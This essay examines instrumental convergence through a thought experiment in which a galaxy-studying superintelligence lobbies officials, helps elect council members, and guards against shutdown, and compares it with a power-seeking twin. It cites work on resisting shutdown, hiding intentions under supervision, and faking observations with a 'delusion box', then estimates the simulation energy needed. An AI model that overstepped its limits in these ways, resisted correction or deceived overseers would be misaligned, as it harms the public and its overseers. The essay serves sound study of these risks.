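# Whether a superintelligence that seeks knowledge would take control of energy and compute, and why this looks the same as seeking power

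## The galaxy-formation case and the argument it makes

The galaxy-formation case is a thought experiment about a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning and persuasion. The system's only goal is to learn how galaxies form. To learn more, it needs more compute, meaning more chips and more operations in a given time. The chips need energy, and getting more energy depends on utilities, officials and voters, so the system starts to influence them. An outside observer sees a machine gathering control over resources and institutions, and may well conclude that control was its goal.

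In July 2023, Elon Musk said his company xAI aimed to build a general AI whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe, and he called a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" system the safest kind (Fortune, 2023). If the reasoning in the galaxy case is right, curiosity alone would not make such a system safe.

That reasoning depends on the difference between a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues because reaching it helps with something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives delicious food as an example of something people want for its own sake and plastic as an example of something they make only because it is useful. The two kinds of goal are easy to confuse from behaviour alone. *Instrumental convergence*,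 an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, gives the example of somebody who notices that every airline passenger has bought a ticket and concludes that passengers must enjoy buying tickets, when they only wanted to get somewhere.

Power here is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including by controlling resources and other people's choices. A homeowner with savings and a friend on the town council can extend the house, open a shop on the ground floor, or stop the neighbours from doing either, and has that power before deciding how to use it. Formal definitions differ, but in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) thinks of power roughly as the number of options an agent has, and suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

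### The case, decision by decision

In the galaxy-formation case, operators give a knowledge-seeking system, K, a fixed set of machines and leave it to work. K simulates how gas and dark matter collapse into galaxies, compares the results with telescope surveys, and finds that its simulations are too coarse to settle its questions. It starts by rewriting the software, which is the easiest fix because the work is done once and speeds up every later run. Eventually the code can't get much faster and the machines are fully used, so K asks for more machines. The operators like the results and agree. Research groups make requests like this all the time, and nobody would call them attempts to seize power.

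Then the site reaches the limit of what the local grid can deliver, so any additional chips would have no power. K can design a power plant, and perhaps pay for one, but it cannot connect the plant by itself. The utility decides who gets a grid connection, the council decides what can be built on the land, and a regulator issues the permit. Any of them can refuse or delay for years. K can wait, and run coarse simulations for years, or it can try to influence the people who decide. It writes the applications better than any law firm could and drafts testimony for the hearing. It finds out which council members are undecided and what each would want in return, and at the next election it helps elect two more who favour new power lines. By this point K also has a reason to care who runs the company that owns its machines, since new management could give them to another project or switch K off.

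K moves from one step to the next by ordinary economising. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a "resource balance principle", under which a rational system shifts resources towards whichever of its parts would add most to its goal, until the last unit spent on any part adds the same amount. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had in mind things like memory and sensors, but the same logic applies to K. K put chips first while it was short of them. Once it was short of electricity, an extra chip added nothing and an extra permit added a great deal. K therefore had reason to seek permits without any interest in politics for its own sake.

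A different system, P, could run in the same building in place of K. It is exactly as capable as K, but its final goal is power itself. P does not care about galaxies, but it produces good galaxy models because they persuade its operators to hand over more machines. Like K, it asks for chips, hits the limit on electricity, writes the applications and helps the same two candidates into office. A system like P could also arise without anyone deliberately creating it. Carlsmith allows that an AI might come to want power for its own sake because power was correlated with good performance during training.

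### Older versions of the story

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, speculated that a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Omohundro (2007) turned this sort of example into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". One is a drive to acquire resources, namely space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Arbital quotes his central claim that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources."

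Omohundro's own example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) predicts that such a robot would break into other machines to copy itself, steal, and resist anyone who tried to unplug it. In his 2013 account, the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a motive for break-ins and bank robbery. Where somebody else already holds the resources, Omohundro expects systems to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". K's lobbying is close to the milder methods on that list.

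In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) split the reasoning into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care about nothing except counting grains of sand. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing how to reach a goal, not wisdom. Without this thesis, K would be hard to take seriously, because one could reply that such an intelligent system would come to care about something besides galaxies.

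Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked calling these pursuits "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, for example, without feeling any urge to do it.

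Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could use far more resources than one planet supplies. Extra compute would let it run faster and for longer, extra matter could go into backups and defences, and once it could build self-reproducing probes, reaching the next star would take very little further effort. His argument for unlimited acquisition applies to a superintelligence without serious rivals. Expansion may not be worthwhile for a system that lacks efficient ways to turn raw resources into something useful, or that competes with others of similar strength. K at the permit office is a less clear-cut case than the unopposed system Bostrom had in mind, because it is dealing with people who can still refuse it.

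Bostrom's closing example is a system whose only final value is calculating the decimals of pi, and which would turn against the human species if it expected to get more decimals that way. In the same passage, he lists scientific curiosity among the values we should not assume a superintelligence will have. Although K has scientific curiosity, the pi example still applies to K because calculating pi is also a search for knowledge.

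Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in the two papers and that later researchers introduced it. The concept covers staying in existence, gathering resources and getting smarter, because each adds to an agent's power to reach its goals.

### The argument in five premises

Without the council members, the argument goes like this.

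1. K's final goal is open-ended knowledge. However much K knows about galaxies, it could always know a little more.
2. More compute and energy keep yielding more of that knowledge.
3. Control over resources and institutions is an effective way to get compute and energy.
4. A capable system in K's position therefore acquires control.
5. P would do the same over the period in which anyone observes the two systems.

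The conclusion is that the behaviour does not reveal the motive.

If either premise 1 or premise 2 fails, so does the other. Arbital gives a sufficient condition for a goal to call for every available joule: for any plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. A goal that can be completed, such as measuring the mass of the Milky Way to three digits, seems not to meet this condition. But Bostrom argues in a footnote that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking whether it had made 32, with smaller and smaller gains, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. Modest goals can still avoid this demand for energy, but someone has to engineer the agent to have them. Arbital accepts that an agent with a bounded task and a built-in penalty for side effects would probably take only what the task requires.

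The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because an effective way of getting something need not be the best way. In Arbital's example, a traveller could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 plane ticket, but nobody should expect her to buy it when another seller charges $400. K might also have a better option than control, such as improving its algorithms or waiting. If a century of good behaviour would bring K more electricity than lobbying would, K would not seek control, even though control would be an effective means.

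The philosopher David Thorstad finds another gap in the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claims that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot does rob the bank, because it has only one goal. K resembles the robot in this respect, since by stipulation its only reason not to lobby would be that lobbying set back its astronomy. Thorstad's objection therefore has little force within the galaxy case. How far the case applies to real systems depends largely on whether anyone would build and deploy a system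 as single-minded as K, which Thorstad does not think the usual arguments have shown. The case also does not need the third claim, because K can acquire a troubling amount of control over a region's electricity without disempowering humanity.

How much control K acquires will depend on how much effort it takes. Carlsmith observes that most people will not give their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A superintelligence could presumably gain far more of the world's power with that little effort. Tarsney uses decision theory to reach a compatible view, that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power than that of agents with ordinary prospects. Premise 4 would therefore be safer to assume late in K's operation than in its first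 year.

Premises 1 to 4 concern only K and support the claim that K would seek control. The claim that K and P look alike requires premise 5, the only one that involves P. Discussions often treat these two claims as one, though either can be true without the other.

Bostrom's thesis, a tool for predicting what a system will do when nobody knows its goal, bears on whether K would seek control. The claim that K looks like P reverses this inference. If nearly every goal leads to the same behaviour, an observer learns little about the goal from the behaviour. Arbital gives the example of an explorer who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. She can infer that intelligent beings built them for some purpose, but not whether that purpose was making cars or computers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Instrumental Convergence*, uses the example of drivers,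 who have many destinations but almost all stop for fuel. An attendant who sees a driver stop for fuel therefore cannot tell where the driver is going.

But an observer might also see how the resources are used. Suppose K seeks and gains control of most of the region's electricity, then uses all of it to simulate galaxies. P, in the same position, keeps capacity in reserve, buys the companies that might one day oppose it, and stops maintaining the galaxy models. Anyone who can see what the chips are doing can tell K from P. Arbital describes a similar divergence with paperclips, where a system that also valued resources for their own sake might keep them instead of making paperclips. In this version, K seeks power, as premise 4 states, but premise 5 is false.

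K and P can also look the same when neither acquires anything, which makes premise 4 false. Suppose both run under close supervision and can foresee their operators shutting them down at the first bid for influence. K does astronomy with the machines it has, and P does the same while it waits for an opportunity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes roughly this early behavior for a superintelligence with almost any goal. It avoids whatever might lead people to shut it down, at least until it has a copy of itself running where they cannot see it.

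## What it means for a system to seek knowledge

In Premise 1, K has an open-ended goal, to learn how galaxies form. But designers could define "knowledge" in a machine's objective in several ways, and how many chips and how much electricity K would seek depends on which one they chose.

They might have set a fixed accuracy, such as predicting the masses of the galaxies in some survey to within 5%. Once K reached that accuracy, more machines would be worth very little to it, though it could still use them to keep checking its result, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. Counting the job as finished at 99% confidence would remove most of the reason to keep checking.

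Or they might have asked for the most accurate model possible. That goal has no natural stopping point, since halving the error leaves the other half to remove. How much compute K would seek depends on how fast the error falls as compute grows. Prediction errors shrink when the model improves, but also when the world becomes easier to predict, so if K could choose which galaxies counted towards its score, it would choose the most predictable ones.

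The broadest goal is to learn as much as possible about the world. A system with this goal wants observations that change its beliefs, and it loses interest in a galaxy once it can predict everything about it. It would want instruments as well as computers, and it would not favor astronomy over other subjects. K in the thought experiment is a restricted version, for which only discoveries about galaxy formation count.

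### Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents

Most of the mathematical work concerns the broadest goal. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced the knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent that pursues rewards. AIXI needs a kind of teacher to define those rewards, and Orseau wanted an agent that didn't need one.

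The agent starts with a set of hypotheses. Each is a complete account of the world that assigns a probability to every observation that could follow each action. In the most general version, the set contains every account that a computer program could express. The agent also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a starting weight and favors simpler ones. After each observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that observation, then rescaling the weights to add up to one.

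AIXI does all of this too. What changes is the utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximise, which Orseau defined on what the agent learns. Write w(ν) for the weight of hypothesis ν, and ν(e) for the probability that ν gives to an observation e. The agent's own probability for e is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e), summed over all hypotheses ν.

An entropy-seeking agent values an observation by how improbable it was:

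u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e).

This is the surprise in the observation, measured in bits. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined an information-seeking agent, which instead values an observation by how much uncertainty it removes:

u(e) = H(w) − H(w | e), where H(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν).

H(w) is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how unsure the agent is about which hypothesis is true, and H(w | e) is the same quantity after the agent has seen e. The agent has to choose its actions before it knows what it will see, so it works with the expected value,

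Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)], summed over hypotheses and observations.

This is the information gain, or how far an observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs about which account of the world is true. Both agents choose the policy (a full rule for what to do in every situation) with the highest expected total.

### A telescope and a coin

Suppose K has two hypotheses about why large galaxies stop making stars. Either black holes heat the gas, or the supply of fresh gas runs out, and K gives each a probability of one half. A telescope observation will show a glow if black holes are responsible and no glow otherwise. K's probability for the glow is therefore one half, so either result carries −log₂ ½ = 1 bit of surprise. K starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with none, so the information gain is also 1 bit.

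Now K tosses a fair coin. Both hypotheses, and therefore K, give heads a probability of one half, so the toss also carries 1 bit of surprise. Bayes' rule halves both weights and rescaling restores them, so K learns nothing about galaxies or anything else in its set of hypotheses.

| Observation | Expected surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive telescope observation | 1 | 1 |
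| Telescope observation that is right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 |
| Toss of a fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| Roll of a fair die | 2.58 | 0 |

The gap between the two columns is noise, the randomness that would remain even if K knew which hypothesis was true. An entropy-seeking agent values noise as highly as discovery. It is indifferent between the telescope and the coin, and would rather roll the die than use either. Over time it comes to prefer the coin to the telescope, because repeating a decisive observation yields no surprise, while every toss of the coin yields another bit. In a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

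An entropy-seeking K might therefore stop studying galaxies but still seek resources, because more detectors would let it record more static per second and the static would never run out. The information-seeking agent, by contrast, gives the television a value of zero.

### What these agents learn

The strongest results describe the limit of infinite time. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarises them. Both agents come to do as well as possible by their own standard in any computable world without chance. For worlds with chance, Orseau and his co-authors showed that the information-seeking agent does not mistake noise for information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. A Bayesian agent that pursues rewards learns the consequences of actions it takes,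 but may stay wrong forever about those it never tries.

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared the agents in simulated ten-by-ten mazes, averaging results over 50 runs. Each agent could see only whether adjacent squares were walls. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The dispenser mattered to the knowledge-seeking agents only as something to learn about or as a source of noise. When the agents were unsure about the whole layout, the information-seeking agent visited 98.8% of the reachable squares within 200 steps. Two versions of the entropy-seeking agent, which differ in how highly they value very rare events, visited 86.9% and 72.7%.

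In another set of runs, the agents knew the maze's layout and only had to find the dispenser. The information-seeking agent covered 77.2% of the maze and the others about 66%, but results varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points) that this difference is weaker evidence. The information-seeking agent covered less than it had in the unknown maze because it sometimes found the dispenser early. It then had nothing left to learn, so every action was equally worthless to it and it wandered at random.

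This matters for premise 1, because a knowledge-seeker can evidently run out of things to want. It cannot expect to learn more than the uncertainty it starts with. For example, it can expect to gain at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits from finding a dispenser that could be on any of 100 squares. More generally, an agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a finite amount of information to gain, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out.

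So the information-seeking version of K can gain only a limited amount of knowledge. With infinitely many hypotheses, though, it could keep making ever smaller gains forever. For example, however much data K collects, it cannot rule out that gravity will change in the year 3000. These gains could meet Arbital's condition for an unlimited appetite, which requires only that one more joule always allows a slightly better plan. If K instead has to choose among ten theories of galaxy formation, it starts with at most 3.3 bits of uncertainty and may settle the question and stop. Whether K's goal is open-ended therefore depends on both its utility function and the hypotheses its designers gave it.

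### Why K would want compute at all

Orseau's agents learn by observing, but in the galaxy case K mostly wants to run simulations. An ideal Bayesian agent would learn nothing from those. A simulation only works out what a theory implies, and the ideal agent has unlimited computation, so it already knows everything that each of its hypotheses implies. The information gain is therefore zero, as it was for the coin. An ideal K might want a bigger telescope to make new observations, but it would have no use for more chips.

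A real machine can be uncertain about the consequences of its own theory. It can hold the equations for gravity and gas in a small file and not know what sort of galaxies they produce until it runs them. The British statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone, and chess was one of his examples. The rules already settle whether White can force a win from a given position, but a player who has not analysed the position can reasonably judge it even, then change her mind after an hour of thought without learning any new facts about the board.

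For a bounded system like this, running a simulation is a lot like making an observation. Simulations also make real observations more useful. To apply Bayes' rule to a telescope image, K needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to that image, and it may have to simulate millions of galaxies to calculate it. Until it has those probabilities, K can't use the stored image to learn anything about which hypothesis is true.

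Even toy problems can require too much computation. Aslanides and his co-authors note that a six-by-six maze with two possible types of square already allows about 70 billion layouts, too many to hold in memory as separate hypotheses. Their agents used simpler sets of hypotheses, looked six steps ahead and sampled 600 possible futures before each move. For the fully general agents, Leike and Hutter proved that a program can approximate a nearly optimal policy in the limit. Stopping the program at any time gives a preliminary answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but there is no way of knowing how long that is. They could not prove the same for the exactly optimal policy and did not expect it to be true.

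A system that approximates one of these agents therefore has a reason to want more computing time, whether or not it studies galaxies. But the guarantees about learning apply to ideal agents, which have no use for compute. Premise 2 holds only for a bounded K, which needs compute because it is not ideal, so the guarantees do not automatically apply to it.

### When information is worth its price

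A system need not value knowledge for its own sake to want it. In 1967 Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, whatever the agent's goal. An agent that decides without looking has to pick the one act that is best on average. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each possible result, and if the result is no help, it can still do what it would have done anyway. In symbols, for acts a and possible results e,

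E[ maxₐ E(u(a) | e) ] ≥ maxₐ E(u(a)).

Suppose K must commit a year of computing to one of its two hypotheses about star formation, and the year is worth 10 units if K picks the true hypothesis and nothing otherwise. If K chooses blindly, it expects 5 units. If it makes the decisive telescope observation first, it expects 10, so the observation is worth 5. The observation that is right 90% of the time raises the expectation from 5 to 9, so it is worth 4. Tossing the coin leaves the expectation at 5, so it is worth nothing but does no harm.

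Good's result applies to P as well. P has a reason to learn anything that might improve its decisions.

The result assumes that observing affects the payoffs only through what the agent learns. If making the decisive observation reduced K's payoff by 6 units, K should choose without it. If asking for telescope time made the operators suspicious, K would have to count that against observing too.

Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which an agent stops exploring altogether because of the reward it would give up. At each step, the agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5, or try another action that will give a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards, or possibly never. It initially assigns a probability of one half to "never", and it discounts reward by 10% per step. On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step counts as 1, trying the uncertain action once at the start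 raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever give a reward is then 1 in 103, and another attempt has an expected value below 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. A reward-seeking agent therefore stops exploring, even though the uncertain action might still produce reward.

For a knowledge-seeker, exploration is exploitation, as Orseau said in the interview, so K lacks the usual reason to stop exploring, which is to collect a safe reward. K can still lose other knowledge by exploring. A chip that runs one simulation cannot run another at the same time, and a request that frightened the operators could end all of K's future research. If K weighs its options properly, it might turn down a great deal of information, but only for the sake of other knowledge.

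### Whether K would deceive itself

An agent that can change its own inputs may find it easier to fake success than to achieve it. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. For K, this could be a program between the telescope and the galaxy model.

They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward. It would start no later than when it assigned the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is one half, that threshold is two thirds. An agent with a fixed goal would feed itself the shortest series of observations that counted as success, and an agent that sought correct predictions would feed itself something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking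 agent would gain nothing by cheating, since it already knows whatever it puts into the box. Orseau explained in the interview that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment".

The possible versions of K differ in the same way. A K whose goal was a fixed level of accuracy, or the most accurate model possible, could overwrite the telescope data with its own predictions and record a perfect match. It would then have no need for finer simulations, but it would not be harmless, because it would have to keep running to go on receiving the fake data. Ring and Orseau argued that if the environment can also rewrite an agent's code, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can end up behaving exactly like one whose only goal is survival. An agent with a fixed goal might seek safety "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating". The knowledge-seeking agent also protects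 its code, but only so that it can go on learning.

These arguments are mostly informal, and Ring and Orseau label them "statements" and "arguments" where they have no proof. They claim that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box *consistently*. They argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They also used the kind of agent that noise can capture, and Orseau later granted that staring at a detuned television could well count as self-delusion. These agents also have an incentive to cheat because their goals refer to their observations. A K whose goal referred to the actual galaxies would not count doctored data as success, if anyone knew how to specify such a goal.

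Another problem is that a K with bounded reasoning, unlike an ideal agent, may not know what its own program will put into the box. It does not know the trillionth digit of pi, or what galaxies would look like if gravity were twice as strong, until it has done the calculation. If its designers counted every answer as knowledge, K could spend all its time on questions like these and learn nothing about real galaxies. It would never run out of questions, and more machines would always let it answer more of them. This K would satisfy premise 1 better than one that studied real galaxies.

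### The danger to the explorer

Unlimited exploration can also destroy an agent. Cohen and his co-authors studied reward-seeking agents that explore enough to guarantee that, in any computable world, they will eventually act as well as any agent could from their position. They proved that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, unless the real world offers near-maximal rewards forever. An incapacitated agent, as they define it, can no longer bring about its own destruction, which for an advanced agent in the real world would be a huge loss of ability.

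The proof relies on the fact that such an agent must keep trying every action. However often an action has failed, there is a possible world, identical to the real one so far, in which one more attempt brings maximal reward forever, and the agent's guarantee must hold in that world too. If each attempt at something dangerous carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he would never find out because he never tried.

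The theorem applies to any event, not only the agent's own destruction. If an explorer of this kind could cause a regional blackout, it would eventually either cause one or lose the ability to.

The theorem does not apply to K, because K does not seek reward and is not guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible in every world. K can refuse an experiment that has a 1% chance of ending its research, since it would learn nothing once destroyed. The information-seeking agent avoids traps for the same reason. But K has to recognise the danger first, and it would accept the risk if it expected to learn enough. It would count harm to anyone else against an experiment only if the harm reduced what K could learn.

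Cohen and his co-authors proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human, and hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to gain a lot of information. They proved that in the limit Mentee earns at least as much reward as its mentor and almost never hands over control. For a system like K, the equivalent would be letting astronomers decide which risky experiments to run. The protection would be only as good as the astronomers' judgement, and K could miss discoveries from experiments they never thought to try.

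## How much compute and energy a better model of galaxies would need

Premise 2 is that more compute and energy keep yielding more knowledge about galaxies. Astronomers already run simulations like K's on some of the world's largest computers, and their published figures are enough for a rough estimate of what K would need.

### How a galaxy simulation works

A simulation starts with matter spread almost evenly through a large box, with slight ripples in density, as in the early universe. The program divides the matter into particles or cells and advances them in small time steps to the present day.

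Gravity pulls matter from thinner regions into denser ones. Dark matter, which makes up most matter, collapses into clumps called halos, and galaxies form inside them. Every particle in a simulation attracts every other, so calculating each pair separately would take roughly N² calculations for N particles. Programs reduce this to about N log N by treating a distant clump as a single heavy particle.

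Gas is harder to simulate than dark matter. Both fall inwards under gravity, but gas also has pressure, loses heat as radiation, and is blown back out of galaxies when stars explode. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) describes Frontier-E, a simulation of both gas and dark matter that ran for 196 hours on 9,000 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States. The same simulation with gravity alone took just under 12 hours.

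Even the most detailed cosmological simulations cannot follow individual stars. In TNG50, introduced in *First Results from the TNG50 Simulation* (Pillepich, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a typical gas cell has the mass of 85,000 Suns. The program therefore uses approximate recipes for whatever happens inside a cell. *The IllustrisTNG Simulations* (Nelson, Springel and colleagues, 2018) lists the recipes for the project that includes TNG50. For example, gas above a certain density turns into stars, and a black hole heats or pushes the gas around it, depending on how fast the black hole takes in matter. The team tuned these recipes until the simulated galaxies broadly matched real ones in properties such as mass and size. *Modeling Galaxy Formation in Cosmological Simulations with CRK-HACC* (2025) describes similar recipes for Frontier-E.

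The largest run with gas in *The FLAMINGO project* (2024) covers a huge volume coarsely. *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy* (Hirashima, Harada and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of only the Milky Way, in much finer detail, that used nearly all of Fugaku, a supercomputer at the Japanese research institute RIKEN.

| Simulation | Region | Particles or cells | Mass of one gas element, in Suns |
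|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMINGO, largest run with gas | Cube 9 billion light years across | 280 billion | about 1 billion |
| Frontier-E | Cube 15 billion light years across | 4 trillion | about 300 million |
| TNG50 | Cube 170 million light years across | 20 billion | 85,000 |
| RIKEN Milky Way run | One galaxy | 300 billion | 0.75 |

The gas masses for FLAMINGO and Frontier-E are estimates based on the average density of matter in the universe. Frontier-E represents a galaxy like the Milky Way with only about 600 dark matter particles and some gas. It was still the largest simulation with gas in July 2026, according to *OpenCosmo* (2026). *Introducing the Lumina project* (2026) presents the largest run so far with the code behind TNG50. That run also follows the radiation that ionised the early universe's gas.

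### Why twice the detail costs sixteen times as much

Suppose K wants to halve the size of the smallest thing it can resolve, without shrinking the box. If the box has side L and each element has side ℓ, the number of elements is

N = (L/ℓ)³.

Halving ℓ therefore gives eight times as many elements. The time steps have to shrink too. In one step, a pressure wave must not travel further than about one element, or the calculation becomes unstable, so the longest safe step is about ℓ divided by the speed of the wave. Half the length means half the step and twice as many steps. The total work is proportional to

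(1/ℓ)³ × (1/ℓ) = 1/ℓ⁴, or equivalently N^(4/3),

and each halving costs 8 × 2 = 16 times as much. This ignores the logarithm in the gravity calculation, which grows slowly. Hirashima and colleagues use the same exponent of 4/3 to estimate what older methods would have cost at their resolution.

TNG50 exists in four versions, each resolving lengths half as long as the one before. If each halving takes 16 times the computation, the finest version should take 16³, or about 4,100, times as much as the coarsest. Even the finest is too coarse for the faintest dwarf galaxies, whose stars have a combined mass of less than 100,000 Suns. To represent such a galaxy with 100 particles, TNG50 would need particles 85 times lighter and about 370 times the computation.

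The factor of sixteen may be too low around supernovae, because a finer simulation also resolves denser gas, which needs shorter time steps. Hirashima and colleagues expect the time step for the hot gas around a supernova to shrink in proportion to the particle's mass raised to the power 5/6. Halving the resolved length cuts each particle's mass to an eighth, so this gas would need about 5.7 times as many steps. Programs can limit the short steps to the particles that need them, but on a very large machine this leaves most processors idle while a few finish their work.

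The number of particles alone is a poor guide to how much computing time a simulation needs, because the length of the time steps matters so much. *GINKAKU* (2026) reports a run with 232 billion particles that finished in under a day on 6% of Fugaku. The Milky Way run had only slightly more particles, but it would need the whole machine for about three years to simulate ten billion years. Each particle in the GINKAKU run had the mass of tens of millions of Suns, so the run could take much longer steps.

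So far, the extra detail has changed the results. *Resolving galaxy formation in the early Universe with BonFIRE and CampFIRE* (2026) describes how astronomers re-simulated a small region at two higher resolutions. The first run took about 365,000 processor-hours to cover the universe's first billion years. The finer run took 860,000 and covered only the first 550 million. More galaxies appeared at higher resolution, so the coarser runs had undercounted them, and Premise 2 holds at this scale.

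### From today's simulations to single stars

Estimating the energy needed to simulate Frontier-E's whole volume in enough detail to represent single stars requires two outside figures, for which round numbers are enough. Frontier draws about 25 megawatts, and the world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year.

1. At 25 megawatts, Frontier-E's 196 hours used about 5 gigawatt-hours. The world uses that much electricity in five seconds.
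2. A gas particle in Frontier-E weighs about 300 million Suns. Reducing that to one Sun takes 300 million times as many particles.
3. Work grows as N^(4/3), so the new simulation takes about 200 billion times as much of it.
4. Multiplying 5 gigawatt-hours by 200 billion gives a billion terawatt-hours, or about 33,000 years of the world's electricity.

The estimate assumes today's chips and software, and a scaling rule that holds well beyond any simulation yet run. It could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

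The Milky Way run gives a separate check. Each step covered 2,000 years and took 20 seconds, so ten billion years would need five million steps, or 3.2 years of computing. If Fugaku draws 30 megawatts, that is 0.8 terawatt-hours, about as much electricity as the world uses in 15 minutes. TNG50's box contains as much matter as about 4,500 Milky Ways, so simulating all of it this way would use about six weeks of the world's electricity. Scaling the Frontier-E estimate down to the same box gives 17 days. The two methods agree within a factor of three, though partly by luck, because the machines and programs are so different.

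The compute and energy K would need therefore depend heavily on what it wants to model. It could model a single galaxy on an existing machine. But the RIKEN team started with an already formed galaxy, including its disc of stars, and published timings rather than a full history. Modelling how that galaxy formed would mean following the surrounding gas and the smaller galaxies that fell into it. If K wanted to model the full variety of galaxies, including the rarest, it would need to simulate a volume closer to Frontier-E's.

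It would also need storage. One saved state of Frontier-E takes up 150 to 180 terabytes, so the star-by-star version would need about 50 billion terabytes. A patient K could spread its electricity use over centuries, but it would need all of that storage from the start.

The same rule can be run in the other direction, to show how much detail a given amount of energy would buy.

| Energy for one run | Halvings of length beyond Frontier-E | Mass of one gas particle |
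|---|---|---|
| Frontier-E as it ran | 0 | 300 million Suns |
| The world's electricity for a year | 5.6 | 2,500 Suns |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth in a year | 9.5 | 0.7 Suns |
| The Sun's entire output for a year | 17.3 | about two Moons |

With all the world's electricity for a year, K could halve the size of the smallest detail in its model fewer than six times. A year of the Sun's entire output, roughly a billion trillion times the energy Frontier-E used, would allow only twelve more halvings. More energy would always improve the model, as premise 2 requires, but each halving would take sixteen times as much energy as the last.

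### Cheaper ways to compute

In the thought experiment, K rewrites its software before asking for machines, and there is clearly room to make the software faster. The Milky Way run used only 0.9% of Fugaku's theoretical peak speed, largely because the processors had to exchange so much data. Frontier-E sustained about 24% of Frontier's peak, so running closer to peak could make it at most four times faster.

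A new method can save far more computation than tuning an old one. For 300 billion particles, grouping distant clumps instead of calculating every pair reduces the gravity work by a factor of several billion, more than any power plant could have made up for. K cannot expect to repeat that saving. With grouping, the work for N particles is proportional to N log N, which is only about 38 times N for a simulation of this size, and a program has to handle each particle at least once per step. Further large savings would have to come from using fewer particles or fewer steps.

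The RIKEN team saved steps by replacing part of the physics with a neural network. A supernova would normally force the program to take very short steps. To avoid this, the program cuts out a cube of gas 60 parsecs (about 200 light years) across and sends it to a separate processor, where the network predicts what the gas will look like 100,000 years later. The program advances the rest of the galaxy in steps of 2,000 years and puts the predicted gas back after 50 steps. The team had trained the network on detailed simulations of single explosions, and found that galaxies simulated with it had realistic star formation rates and outflows.

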